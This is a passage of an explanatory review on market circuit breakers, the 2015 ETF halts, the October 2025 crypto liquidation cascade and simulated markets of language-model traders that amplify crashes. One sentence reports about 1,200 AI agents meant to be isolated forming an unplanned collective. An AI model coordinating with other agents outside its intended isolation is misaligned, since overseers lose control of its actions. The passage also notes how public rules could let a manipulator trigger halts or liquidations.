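Exchange-traded funds had 1,058 of the 1,278 halts, or 83 percent, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. They made up less than a fifth of the securities traded. These figures include a few similar products that are not legally funds. Only 327 funds had any halts, with an average of about three each.

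Arbitrage should keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but market makers who buy an underpriced fund and sell those shares need to be able to value and sell them. At 9:40, almost half of the NYSE's shares had still not opened there (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015, *US Equity Market Structure*), and trading in some other shares was halted. Another safeguard, a limit on selling borrowed shares, applied to more than 2,000 securities that day. Market makers often sell borrowed shares in such trades, so the rule could have slowed them down, though the fund analyst Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump*, doubts that it contributed.

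In the usual explanation, the loop began when market makers who could not value or sell a fund's shares lowered or withdrew their bids for the fund. Sell orders then pushed the fund's price down to its lower band, and the exchange halted trading in the fund. Market makers often offset the risk of holding one fund by selling a similar one. Once the similar fund was halted too, they had another reason to withdraw, so more prices fell and more halts followed. This last step is plausible, but a count of halts can't confirm it because the count doesn't show who withdrew or why.

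Two funds are counterexamples to the first step. QQQ, which tracks the Nasdaq-100 index, holds no NYSE-listed shares, and all of its companies opened on time. According to Nadig, its price still fell as far below the value of its shares as the price of IVV, the second-largest fund that tracks the S&P 500. IVV is the other counterexample. It holds the same companies as SPY, so anyone who could value one fund could value the other. Yet the National Law Review's *SEC Calls for Enhanced Scrutiny of Exchange-traded Funds (ETFs)* quotes the SEC staff's finding that SPY traded above the value of its shares until 9:37, while IVV traded at a substantial discount until 9:43. A lack of bids in each fund's own order book explains these cases better than doubt about what the shares were worth. Novick and colleagues, who stress the trouble with the underlying shares, worked for BlackRock, which sells IVV.

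### How the halts slowed the recovery

Novick and colleagues count 505 halts at the lower price band and 773 at the upper one, so 60 percent of the halts interrupted a rise.

One reason was a rule at NYSE Arca, an exchange that lists many funds. The exchange reopened trading after a halt with an auction, but the rule limited the auction price to a narrow range around the last trade, only 1 percent for some securities. Another reason was that the bands shrank to their normal width at 9:45, in the middle of the recovery. The table shows a hypothetical fund whose shares are worth $46.00 throughout. Its reference price is $45.00 when bids run out at 9:41, and buyers return during the first halt.

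| Time | Event | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 9:41 | Falls to the lower band (10 percent) and halts | $40.50 |
| 9:46 | Reopens at the highest price the auction rule allows | $40.91 |
| 9:47 | Rises to the upper band (now 5 percent) and halts | $42.96 |
| 9:52 | Reopens at the highest price the auction rule allows | $43.39 |
| 9:53 | Rises to the upper band and halts | $45.56 |
| 9:58 | Reopens at its full value | $46.00 |

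Buyers were willing to pay $46.00 at 9:46 but had to wait another twelve minutes. One shortage of bids led to three halts, two of them on upward price moves, which roughly matches the real pattern. An investor who sold at $40.91 lost more than 11 percent of the fund's value because of a rule meant to prevent extreme prices. According to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*, SEC staff similarly concluded that Arca's limits held back the rebound and may have caused further halts. The ICI, which represents fund companies, argued that the halts had worked and blamed the exchanges' uncoordinated reopening rules.

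The gap between a fund's price and the value of its holdings is cleaner evidence of interaction than the fall in the market, because news about the companies should affect the fund and its holdings equally. The episode also complicates the claim that nobody can predict such states. The rules in the table were public, so somebody could have worked out the slow recovery beforehand without knowing any firm's trading program. Predicting which funds would suffer was harder, because the SEC staff found that extreme moves hit some funds but not others much like them. The staff did find one useful predictor, the ratio of a fund's average daily trading volume to its number of shares, but only after the event.

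A manipulator can use the same public rules to work out the price at which a halt will begin. On a normal day, causing a halt in a large fund would be difficult, because somebody would buy shares offered 5 percent too cheaply long before the 15 seconds were up. Causing one would have been easier on 24 August, but nobody is known to have tried.

### Repairs

The NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* describes how the exchange widened its auction limits, made halts extend automatically when buying and selling were too far out of balance, and stopped accepting stop orders. Brokers could still hold stop orders on their own computers. Since November 2017, every exchange has had to wait for the listing exchange to hold its auction before resuming trading after a halt. If an auction fails to match buyers and sellers, it runs longer with a wider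 range of allowed prices. Under these rules, the fund in the example could have reopened near $46.00 after one halt.

In 2019 the SEC also approved an end to the doubled bands in the morning. More than 21 percent of all halts and 15-second warnings had come in the five minutes after 9:45, just over 1 percent of the trading day. Many occurred because the bands had just narrowed, not because the shares had become more volatile. The exchanges calculated that using narrower bands from the start could quadruple the number of halts and warnings in shares at the opening, but they expected traders to adapt.

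There is decent evidence that the system works on ordinary days. More than 90 percent of the 15-second warnings end within five seconds, and exchanges have had to cancel large numbers of trades in a single share less often than before. But one early analysis found more halts and cancelled trades in smaller companies' shares than under the previous system. The SEC suspects that faulty reference prices, since corrected, caused this.

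In 2025 the market had 97,195 warnings and 10,763 halts, or about 43 halts a day. Funds made up 38 percent of all securities but, by a rough count from the LULD Operating Committee's published averages, only about 4 percent of the halts. Their share in August 2015 was 83 percent, but that figure covers one severely disrupted morning, while the 2025 figure covers a whole year. That year did include the tariff turmoil of April. The committee sees no need to change the bands, but its members represent the organisations that run them. The SEC has not always agreed with the members, and in September 2024 it refused to move nearly all funds into the group with the tighter bands (Federal Register, 2024).

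Overnight trading will be the next test of the safeguards, as several exchanges plan to trade for 23 hours a day. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets price bands of 20 percent for most shares from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. These bands are expected to start on 6 December 2026. Reaching a band will not automatically halt trading. If an exchange declares a halt, it will last for the rest of the night, so trading resumes only when more buyers and sellers are likely to be present. In the SEC's *Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the exchanges concede that the bands may keep some prices from adjusting to news.

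### Slowing everyone by 350 microseconds

Another approach is to slow trading all the time instead of stopping it in an emergency. In autumn 2016 the exchange IEX began to send orders through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds. The delay is meant to make trading fairer to slower traders. IEX's own computer receives price changes from other exchanges without the delay, so it can adjust standing orders linked to the market price before a fast trader can take advantage of them.

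Neil Johnson, who had led the study of ultrafast extreme events, warned in *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) that nobody knew what such a delay would do to the market as a whole. *Science* published a version of the article as *To Slow or Not?* (2017). Johnson thought that well-chosen delays might even make markets more stable, but that researchers could not find out without expensive data recorded to the microsecond.

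A simple calculation shows why delay can be dangerous. Suppose a price is 10 cents too high, and trading programs overcorrect the error by a fifth in each round. If they use the current price, the error goes from 10 cents to −2, 0.4 and −0.1, and soon disappears. If they follow the same rule but use the previous round's price, and the error was also 10 cents then, it goes to −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1, 12.9, −10.1 and −25.5, and the swings keep growing.

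Johnson's example from a real market is half a second of trading in shares of the oil company Suncor. Reports of trades on several exchanges reached the public data feed late and in three bunches. The price's behavior changed a few milliseconds after each bunch. Its trend shifted after the first, it began to fluctuate widely after the second, and it collapsed after the third. Johnson suggests that programs relying on this feed reacted to each bunch as if it were a sudden burst of trading.

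The example shows an association but doesn't establish a cause, because heavy trading could explain both the delays and the price changes, as with the late SPY reports of 6 May 2010. It is also easy to find some price change after any chosen moment in such a busy half second. A proper test would collect many bunches of late reports, including those that no price change followed, and compare them with equally busy periods without late reports.

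These delays also differed from IEX's. They occurred before IEX introduced its coil, and they must have varied in length, because trades made at different times appeared in the feed together. A constant delay makes information older but cannot by itself bunch it together, because two orders sent a millisecond apart still arrive a millisecond apart. The overcorrecting programs are therefore a better argument for caution about IEX's delay than Suncor is, though whether 350 microseconds would matter depends on how fast and how strongly real programs react.

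### One price for everyone in the batch

In frequent batch auctions, the exchange collects orders over a short interval, for example a tenth of a second, then fills as many as possible at a single price. The order of arrival within the interval does not matter, which removes the advantage of tiny differences in speed without using a coil of cable to delay orders.

Suppose a market maker offers 1,000 shares at $50.00, and news raises their value to $50.10. In continuous trading, a fast trader can buy the shares a microsecond before the market maker cancels the offer, and the market maker loses $100. In a batch auction, the market maker usually has time to cancel. If it doesn't cancel in time, the fast traders have to outbid one another. If three of them each bid for 1,000 shares, at $50.07, $50.08 and $50.09, the shares sell at $50.09, the only price in whole cents at which supply equals demand,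 and the market maker loses $10.

This makes trading fairer to market makers, who may respond by offering more shares at better prices. A deeper order book should in turn make crashes less likely. The argument is reasonable but indirect. When Inverso and colleagues list the expected benefits of batch auctions, they add "arguably" only to improved stability.

The thin order book from the earlier example shows where the argument could fail. It holds bids for 11,000 shares, from $50.00 down to $48.50. If a market order to sell 10,000 shares arrives and nobody adds a bid during the interval, the batch auction price is $48.50. The price falls as far as in continuous trading, and the seller receives $485,000 instead of $490,950 because every share sells at the lowest price. A program set to sell after a 2 percent drop will then send its order into the next batch. But if market makers add bids for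 10,000 shares at $49.90 before the interval ends, the price is $49.90 and the drop is too small to trigger that program.

Ordinary auctions have a mixed record in crises. In 2010 trading in the E-mini resumed with an auction after the five-second pause, and the price steadied. In 2015 the large companies whose shares fell by more than 20 percent had just opened with an auction. An auction can balance only the orders already sent, and far more selling arrived in the minutes after it than it had absorbed.

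### Conditions for a brake to work

A price band works if the trades of the last few minutes give roughly the right price. In a flash crash they usually do, because the companies are worth as much as before. After important news, the same band keeps the price from reaching its new level, and after a bad opening or reopening price, the band is set around that wrong price. The software uses only prices, so it treats all three cases alike.

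A halt works if there are buyers who only need time, and if the trouble is confined to what the exchange halts. Both conditions seem to have held for the E-mini in 2010, which traded in a single order book. In 2015 the exchanges halted hundreds of funds separately and at different times, although their prices depended on one another. A market-wide halt would have avoided that problem, but triggering one required an index that reflected current prices.

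Delays and batch auctions help when the damage comes from a race to be first, but they do much less against crowding. If a hundred programs sell on the same signal, a delay of 350 microseconds makes them all sell 350 microseconds later, and a batch auction puts all their orders in the same batch. Both methods depend on somebody choosing to buy, whereas cryptocurrency exchanges that use automatic deleveraging close traders' positions by force.

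## The cryptocurrency liquidation cascade of 10 October 2025

On 10 October 2025, shortly after President Trump announced an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese imports, cryptocurrency exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of their customers' positions within a few hours. The closures affected about 1.6 million accounts and were roughly ten times as large as in any earlier episode. In *Where does the criticality live?*, Garcia Seuma (2026) writes that the feedback behind them is "written into the exchange rulebook", which makes the day an awkward example of an unplanned collective state. It is also a good test of prediction, because every trader's position on one exchange, Hyperliquid, was public.

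### How an exchange closes a position by force

Most of these positions were in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. A long position gains when the price rises and a short position gains when it falls, so one side's gains are the other side's losses. Traders deposit a fraction of the position's value as collateral, called margin. Leverage is the size of the position divided by the margin. Crypto exchanges offer leverage of up to 125, compared with about 10 to 15 for index futures in Chicago, according to *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025).

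In Chitra's example, a trader deposits $1,000 and takes a long position worth $10,000. A 10 percent price fall would use up the deposit, so the exchange liquidates the position by selling it after a 9 percent fall, while $100 is left. If the price drops so fast that the exchange can sell only after a 12 percent fall, the loss is $1,200, which is $200 more than the deposit covers.

The exchange owes that $200 to traders with short positions. It first draws on an insurance fund. If the fund can't cover the loss, the exchange closes winning positions, which is called automatic deleveraging. It typically picks a short position of the same size and settles it as if the price had fallen by exactly 10 percent. The holder receives $1,000 instead of $1,200 and gains nothing from any further fall. Chitra traces the method to the exchange Huobi in 2015. A year later BitMEX began ranking winning positions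 by profit times leverage and closing the highest-ranked first. Exchanges that use this ranking now handle well over 95 percent of the trading.

### Three groups of borrowers

The price fall that triggers a liquidation depends on the leverage *L* and on the maintenance margin *m*, the smallest share of the position's current value that the trader's remaining margin may reach. After a fall of *f*, a coin bought for $1 is worth 1 − *f*, and the margin left is 1/*L* − *f*. Liquidation starts when the second number drops to *m* times the first, so

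*f* = (1/*L* − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

In *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III*, Novotny (2026) uses the term "margin buffer" for how far the price can fall before a leveraged long position is liquidated. With a maintenance margin of 1 percent, the buffer is 4.0 percent at 20 times leverage, 9.1 percent at 10 times and 19.2 percent at 5 times.

Suppose three groups of traders bought the same coin at $100 with these three levels of leverage, and every million coins sold lowers the price by $1. Bad news then lowers the price to $95.

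| Leverage | Liquidated below | Coins sold | Price before and after | Margin per coin | Average loss per coin | Money missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | $95.96 | 5 million | $95 to $90 | $5 | $7.50 | $12.5 million |
| 10 times | $90.91 | 10 million | $90 to $80 | $10 | $15.00 | $50 million |
| 5 times | $80.81 | 10 million | $80 to $70 | $20 | $25.00 | $50 million |

News that justified a 5 percent fall has caused a 30 percent fall. The last group could have survived news almost four times as bad if the other groups had not been forced to sell. If the first group had held four million coins instead of five, the price would have stopped at $91.00, nine cents above the next threshold, and the other two groups would have kept their positions.

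Automatic deleveraging would also have stopped this cascade. If the exchange closes the second group's positions directly against winning short positions, no sell order reaches the order book and the price stays at $90. But this can cause selling elsewhere. If the exchange closes a short position that a market maker held to protect an equal holding of coins, the market maker may then have to sell the coins.

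### From the announcement to the low

Traders had borrowed heavily before the announcement. Binance, the largest exchange, counted more than $100 billion of open positions in bitcoin derivatives (review summarised in Cryptonewz, 2026).

The steep fall began around 20:50 UTC (4:50 p.m. in New York). CoinGecko puts liquidations in the single minute of 21:15 at $3.21 billion. From 21:16 to 21:21, Hyperliquid closed winning positions in several waves. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) describes a first wave of $177 million, mostly in small coins such as Fartcoin, and a third of $387 million, mainly in large ones such as ether and bitcoin. It gives a total of $2.05 billion for the whole day. According to Binance's *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures*, prices reached their low between 21:20 and 21:21.

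Order books had thinned in the meantime. In the companion paper *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, Garcia Seuma (2026) used Hyperliquid's quotes to measure how far a trade of a given size would move the price. For six major coins, the price would have moved 3 to 9 times as far as before on average, and more than 500 times as far at the worst moment.

Bitcoin fell 14 percent in under eight hours, according to the data company Santiment. Litecoin lost 51 percent, Toncoin 41 percent and Dogecoin 39 percent in less than one hour. A few coins fell much further on Binance, which said that sellers had run into buy orders placed years earlier (The Block, *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses*, 2025). These forgotten orders let trades go through at very low prices, as the one-cent placeholder bids had in May 2010.

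Bitcoin itself did not have a flash crash in the strict sense, because its price recovered only about half of its fall in two days. *Inside the $19B Flash Crash*, by insights4vc, reports forced sales on Hyperliquid at prices from $122,700 down to $100,700 between 9 and 11 October, and a price of about $112,000 by 12 October. The unrecovered half of the fall may have been a reasonable response to the tariffs.

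The $19 billion figure is the total size of the liquidated positions, not the money that traders lost. At an average leverage of 10, the margin behind them would have been $1.9 billion. Brave New Coin's *Binance Announces Some User Compensation After $20 Billion Market Crash* (2025) attributes only $2.4 billion of the total to Binance, which is surprisingly little for the largest exchange. Binance no longer publishes its records of individual liquidations, so outsiders can't easily check this number. CoinGecko reports that about 70 percent of liquidations, or $6.93 billion, took place within 40 minutes, but that amount is little more than a third of $19 billion.

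### Three tokens that lost their value on one exchange

Binance let customers use three tokens, USDe, WBETH and BNSOL, as margin. USDe is a stablecoin, a token meant to always be worth one dollar. WBETH and BNSOL represent ether and solana coins that their owners have locked up to earn interest. On Binance that evening, USDe fell to about 65 cents, and the other two fell much further. On other markets, USDe stayed close to a dollar, and its issuer paid out more than $1 billion to holders within a few hours, according to The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy*.

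A wrong price for the collateral can cause an exchange to liquidate a position that would otherwise survive. Suppose a trader has deposited 1,000 USDe for a $10,000 long position in bitcoin, and bitcoin falls by 7 percent. The trader has lost $700 and still has $300, enough to keep the position. But if the exchange values USDe at 65 cents, the deposit is worth $650, the account is $50 in debt, and the exchange sells the bitcoin.

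Binance admitted to "technical issues" and paid affected customers about $283 million. Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025) reports that it then offered another $300 million, plus $100 million in cheap loans. Binance denies that the three tokens caused the crash. It says their prices went seriously wrong only after 21:36, a quarter of an hour after the market's low, when about 75 percent of liquidations had already happened. But Garcia Seuma dates the trouble with collateral tokens to 20:50, the start of the steep fall. If Binance's times are right, the faulty prices can't explain the main fall, though they could have affected the remaining quarter of liquidations. AMBCrypto reports that Binance accepts that the faulty prices contributed to some liquidations.

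Star Xu, who runs the rival exchange OKX, blames the crash on an earlier Binance promotion that paid 12 percent interest on USDe. Customers could borrow against their USDe, buy more of it, and borrow again. If a lender advances 80 cents for each dollar of collateral, $1,000 can grow into nearly $5,000 of USDe, and a modest drop in its price wipes out the original $1,000. Xu and Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, both have a financial interest in the dispute. Zhao called accusations that Binance was responsible for the crash "far-fetched", according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026).

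### What was in the rulebooks

Binance described its auto-deleveraging procedure in *What Is Auto-Deleveraging (ADL) and How Does It Work?* (2019), a page it updated a month before the crash. Hyperliquid went further by also running its rules on a system that anyone can read, as *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) notes. Even so, the security firm OtterSec reconstructed Hyperliquid's software from the outside in *Auto reverse-engineering the Hyperliquid risk engine, with some agentic help*, which suggests that the exchange's documents left some details open.

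An exchange's rules determine when it sells a position and what it does if nobody wants to buy, but not how far the sale moves the price. In the example with three groups, the 30 percent fall also depends on how many coins each group holds and how many bids are in the book, which no rulebook specifies. One exchange's rulebook also doesn't cover what happens when several exchanges sell at once, or when market makers reach their undisclosed risk limits. The feedback loop was therefore known and partly built into the rules, but the size and course of the cascade depended on how the participants interacted.

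The tariff news makes this harder to prove than in 2010, because it justified some fall in prices. The better evidence, as with the exchange-traded funds of August 2015, is a price gap, here between USDe on Binance and on other exchanges. But part of that gap was the fault of one company, Binance, which has since changed its index to rely more on other exchanges' prices.

### Did public positions help anyone predict it?

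In 2010 nobody outside the exchange could see the stop orders waiting below the market price. On Hyperliquid in 2025, an observer could have listed every position with its liquidation price and repeated the three-group calculation with real numbers. This would have given a conditional forecast that if bitcoin fell to a certain price, the exchange would have to close positions of a certain size. Whether bitcoin fell that far depended on the president's decision, which no market data could reveal.

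Even the conditional forecast would have been incomplete. Hyperliquid bases liquidations partly on prices from other exchanges, where positions are mostly hidden. Traders can also add margin or close a position at any time.

Garcia Seuma looked for more general warning signs before seven crashes between 2022 and 2025. A system near a tipping point should recover more slowly from small disturbances, so successive values of a price or other measure should become more alike. Garcia Seuma tested for this with 39 combinations of settings. Before the October 2025 crash, bitcoin's price gave a warning in only 4 of them, while the ratio of aggressive buying to aggressive selling gave one in 29. Before the August 2024 crash, the price gave a warning in 28 and the ratio in only one, so a study of the 2025 crash alone would have picked a signal that failed in 2024.

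One pattern that did hold up was that the ratio became less variable before all six crashes for which data exist. A comparison with 300 ordinary moments suggests that this was more than chance, but two of the six looked no different from ordinary moments, so the pattern would be a poor warning signal.

The companion paper measures the chain reaction by its branching ratio, which is how much further forced selling each dollar of forced selling causes. If the ratio is below 1, the reaction dies out, and the total is 1/(1 − ratio) times the initial amount. In the example with three groups, forced sales caused $25 of the $30 fall, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.83 and a total six times the initial amount. For Hyperliquid on 10 October, Garcia Seuma's main estimate never exceeds 0.2, which would make the total at most a quarter larger than the initial amount.

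The exchange's safeguards may partly explain the low figure, because they absorbed 63 percent of the forced selling without sending it to the order book. In the worst minute, they absorbed $576 million of the $641 million in forced selling, so most of it could not push the price down further.

The estimate is fragile, though. In the worst half hour, $644 million of forced sales reached the order book and bitcoin fell by about 11 percent. Garcia Seuma's regression attributes about 2 of those 11 points to the sales, giving the ratio of 0.2. That ratio depends on putting the effect of each dollar sold at a third of the previous day's, although quotes on the same exchange show that trades were moving prices more than before. With the previous day's effect, the ratio would be 0.59. A second estimate of 0.12 counts everything sold in the first 30 minutes as the initial amount, so it would miss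 any chain reaction faster than that. Both estimates also cover only one exchange, while arbitrage spreads price falls between exchanges.

None of the measures Garcia Seuma could build from earlier data, such as the amount of leverage or the thinness of the order book, predicted how severe a crash would be. A full map of liquidation prices is the obvious candidate, but it is still untested because Hyperliquid's detailed records begin only in May 2025 and include only one large crash. So far, public positions have made a cascade much easier to analyze afterwards, but it is not known whether they make one easier to predict.

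### The accusations of a planned attack

*Binance Under Siege?* (Tsentsura, 2025) describes some traders' belief that the crash was a "precision strike" on Binance. Binance had announced a change in how it would value the three tokens, and anybody could learn of the weakness and exploit it during the eight days before the change. According to ForkLog, attackers allegedly sold $90 million of USDe, triggering $1 billion in liquidations. They also reportedly made $192 million on Hyperliquid by shorting bitcoin and ether minutes before Trump's message.

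The timing of the short positions is suspicious, but it suggests advance knowledge of the tariffs, or luck, rather than manipulation. A trader who knows that bad news is coming can profit without disturbing the market. The sale of USDe is equally ambiguous, since a frightened owner would have sold too. According to Binance's timeline, the tokens collapsed after the market's low, which would be an odd time for an attack meant to cause the crash. No known published evidence connects the seller of the USDe with the owner of the short positions, and ForkLog itself reports that analysts dismiss the idea of a coordinated attack.

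The alleged attack is believable as a technique. If $90 million of sales really led to $1 billion of liquidations, a published rule would have let an attacker trigger liquidations worth eleven times the sales, and the direction of the effect would have been easy to foresee. Chitra mentions an earlier attack on Hyperliquid that used a small coin called JellyJelly, but it was conspicuous enough to prompt emergency measures, so it is not an example of covert control. A public announcement triggered the cascade as a whole, and nobody is known to have steered what followed.

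### Simulated crises without any news

The October cascade can't show whether leverage could produce a crisis without news, so Novotny simulated a market that has none. Some agents in the order book place bids and asks around a mixture of the coin's true value and its current price, and others follow recent price movements. Ten market makers withdraw when prices become volatile, and thirty agents hold leveraged long positions that they must sell if their margin runs low.

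Eightfold leverage caused no forced sales when the bids and asks depended only on true value. When they depended only on the current price, forced sales continued throughout the run, and one side of the book was empty 66 percent of the time. Between these extremes, crises became gradually more common as the weight on true value fell. They occurred in a quarter of runs when that weight was 30 percent, in 69 percent of runs when it was 10 percent, and in every run when it was 5 percent.

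The margin buffer predicted the severity better than leverage alone. When agents had eight times leverage and a 10 percent maintenance margin, the buffer was 2.8 percent and one side of the order book was empty 38.8 percent of the time. With ten times leverage and a 7.5 percent maintenance margin, the buffer was 2.7 percent and one side was empty 39.0 percent of the time. A stricter maintenance margin gives an exchange more time to sell before a trader's money runs out, but it also makes forced sales start sooner. In this model, it was as destabilising as higher leverage.

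Novotny tested the buffer at only one combination of true-value weight and trend following. The model has one market, no automatic deleveraging and no settings taken from real data. It makes a crisis without news plausible but can't be used to estimate how often one would happen.

A second simulation study, *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2026), draws on 66 sharp falls in bitcoin futures from June 2020 to December 2024, 43 of which recovered by at least half. The team gave Mistral-7B, a small language model, summaries of the trading and asked it how aggressively four types of trader would act, how often they would cancel orders, and so on. They then ran 500 simulations with 100 agents based on its answers.

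The language model's settings produced a crash in 17.6 percent of runs, compared with 15.2 percent for hand-picked settings from earlier research and 0.8 percent for settings drawn at random from a wide range. The difference between the model's settings and the hand-picked ones is 12 runs in 500, which could easily be chance, so the model did about as well as experts' guesses. Extreme price changes were still far rarer than in the real data. The crashes are also partly predetermined, because each run takes the lengths of its calm, falling and recovering phases from a real event.

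Pham and colleagues estimate that a moderate reduction in leverage would lower the crash rate from 17.6 to 13.6 percent, while a similar reduction in one-sided trading would hardly change it. This is weak evidence about the effects of limiting borrowing, because their agents face no margin calls and "leverage" is a proxy calculated from the speed and acceleration of price changes. The result is also not evidence of how language models behave in a market, because Mistral-7B only supplied the settings and placed no orders.

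## Simulated markets of language-model traders

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, went further than Pham and colleagues and filled a simulated market with language-model agents.

Language-model traders are slow and complex. One published design, TradingAgents, takes more than four minutes to make a decision because several model-driven roles must first exchange reports. These agents can also read press releases, so they aren't limited to short rules. Johnson and colleagues attributed crowding to programs too short to hold many strategies, so by their argument language-model agents should crowd less. But thousands of agents can run on the same few models and read the same news, and they may then reach the same decision however long they take.

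Outside markets, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated formed an unplanned collective in July 2026, as the evaluation organisation METR reported that August.

### Ten forecasters worth 1.4

Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair of *n* forecasters has errors with the same correlation ρ, they are together worth

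*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten are worth 1.4 if ρ is about 0.68. At that correlation a hundred are worth 1.46, and no number of them is worth more than 1.47. Adding forecasters averages out their individual mistakes but leaves the mistakes they share.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proves a similar result for losses. If many agents share a model, a fault in that model sets a lower limit on the average loss in the worst cases, and adding more agents does not reduce this limit. The numbers in the paper's examples are illustrative, and it does not measure how large the shared faults of today's models are. Nagaraj and Lee both work in the Federal Reserve System but do not write on its behalf.

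### What three models do with 300 shares

To measure how similarly real models trade, Wang and Saxena tested OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna (Luna), DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash (DeepSeek) and Google's gemini-3.5-flash (Gemini). In each case, the model held 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil and had to buy, sell or hold. The price change over the previous five minutes varied across cases from −6 to +6 percent. The shares were either newly bought or worth 3 percent less than the model had paid. In half of the cases, an unsourced headline reported that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. Each model answered 324 times.

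After the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77 percent of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares. Without a headline, the models differed. Luna never traded. When the price had fallen by 6 percent and its position was already losing money, DeepSeek sold 89 percent of the time. Gemini often bought after a fall if its shares were new, but sometimes sold if it had a loss.

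The researchers also replayed four hoaxes. All three models sold everything in response to the fake 2000 press release about Emulex, which had cost the company $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes. On the false Associated Press tweet of 2013 and a fake 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, DeepSeek and Gemini sold at least 90 percent of the time. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 answers, usually citing a lack of confirmation. On a fake tweet in the name of the drug company Eli Lilly, Gemini sold in 97 percent of cases, DeepSeek in 25 percent and Luna never.

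Gemini's caution about one hoax came from memory, which would not help it against a new one. The researchers had replaced Barack Obama's name in the Associated Press tweet with "the President". When they restored the name, Gemini sold in only 28 percent of cases, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax.

### A market with one share and one correct price

The simulated market trades one stock for one hour, in one-second steps. The stock is always worth $100. Value traders know this and buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. Each share that others sell lowers the price by $0.0004 when the price has been calm and by up to five times as much when it has been volatile, which imitates a thinning order book. Every agent starts with 300 shares, decides once every 240 seconds at its own point in the cycle, and buys or sells with the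 probabilities measured for its model.

The price stops falling when the value traders buy as fast as others sell, so a steady sale of *R* shares a second lowers it by *R*/80 dollars. Wang and Saxena use two steady sales as shocks. One program sells 120,000 shares in ten minutes, or 200 a second, which should lower the price by $2.50, and in the simulation the price falls by 2.6 percent. The other sells 220,000 shares in five minutes and lowers the price by 9.2 percent, about as much as the market fell on 6 May 2010. The third shock is the false headline, which hardly moves the price without agents.

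The researchers count a fall to at least 5 percent below the true value as a flash crash, and a fall to at least 10 percent below it as a severe one. They ran each combination 50 times. The table shows what happened after the false headline when all agents followed DeepSeek's decisions. The middle column gives the result of the formula above when 14 out of 15 agents see the headline, as they did in the simulation.

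| Agents | Fall if they sold at a perfectly even rate | Runs with a flash crash |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 percent | 2 percent |
| 150 | 2.2 percent | 30 percent |
| 200 | 2.9 percent | 92 percent |
| 300 | 4.4 percent | 100 percent |
| 400 | 5.8 percent | 100 percent |

Sales by 200 agents can crash the market because each agent sells all its shares in one order, and by chance several orders arrive close together. The same sales spread evenly would not cause a crash. One order lowers the price by 12 cents in a calm market and by 60 cents once impact has risen fivefold. In Wang and Saxena's tests, 200 agents never crashed the market when the thinning was removed or when each agent split its sale into four orders. With split orders, 400 agents still crashed it every time.

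Replacing DeepSeek with Luna or Gemini changes the crash rates by at most eight percentage points. Luna ignores price changes, so Luna agents crash the market without reacting to one another, just as Chiodo and Müller's electricity companies would overload the grid by all choosing two in the morning. The headline crashes therefore come more from a shared model and a shared signal than from interaction.

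### Crashes with no attacker

The runs without a headline are better evidence for interaction. In these runs, the smaller program starts to sell, and if the agents did nothing, the price would fall by 2.6 percent and then recover. But DeepSeek agents sell when the price falls and they have a loss, which lowers the price further and leads other agents to sell. The fall became a flash crash in 32 percent of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and 94 percent with 300. With 800, it became a severe crash in 98 percent of runs. Luna agents made no difference, while Gemini agents bought some of the cheap shares but still caused a flash crash in 58 percent of runs with 600 agents and 92 percent with 800.

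No agent's instructions mention a crash, no news arrives, and the same sale causes no crash when the agents are absent. The random noise is the same in every comparison, so only the agents' decisions can explain the difference.

The percentages are less exact than they look, because each decision rule rests on nine answers for each market situation. When the researchers redrew those nine answers at random 30 times, the middle 90 percent of crash rates ranged from 40 to 100 percent for 300 DeepSeek agents and from 0 to 100 percent for 800 Gemini agents. DeepSeek's tendency to amplify a fall is well supported, but Gemini's is not.

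Without agents, the larger shock would lower the price by 9.2 percent. With 200 DeepSeek agents the price fell by 13.8 percent on average, with 400 by 17.3 percent, and with 800 by 23.7 percent. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the price fell by 35.9 percent, because they had time to react to one another's sales before the value traders caught up.

### Brakes that don't ask the model

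Wang and Saxena tested three safeguards that work outside the language model or check what reaches it. The "fast path" freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually large fall within 60 seconds (roughly 0.2 percent in this market). Hard limits stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3 percent of a full position, and keep it from holding more than 300 shares. Corroboration lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents, and also includes the exchanges' own price bands and pauses (LULD).

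| Safeguard | False headline | Smaller sell program | Larger sell program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents, for comparison | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| LULD | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Fast path | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Fast path and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

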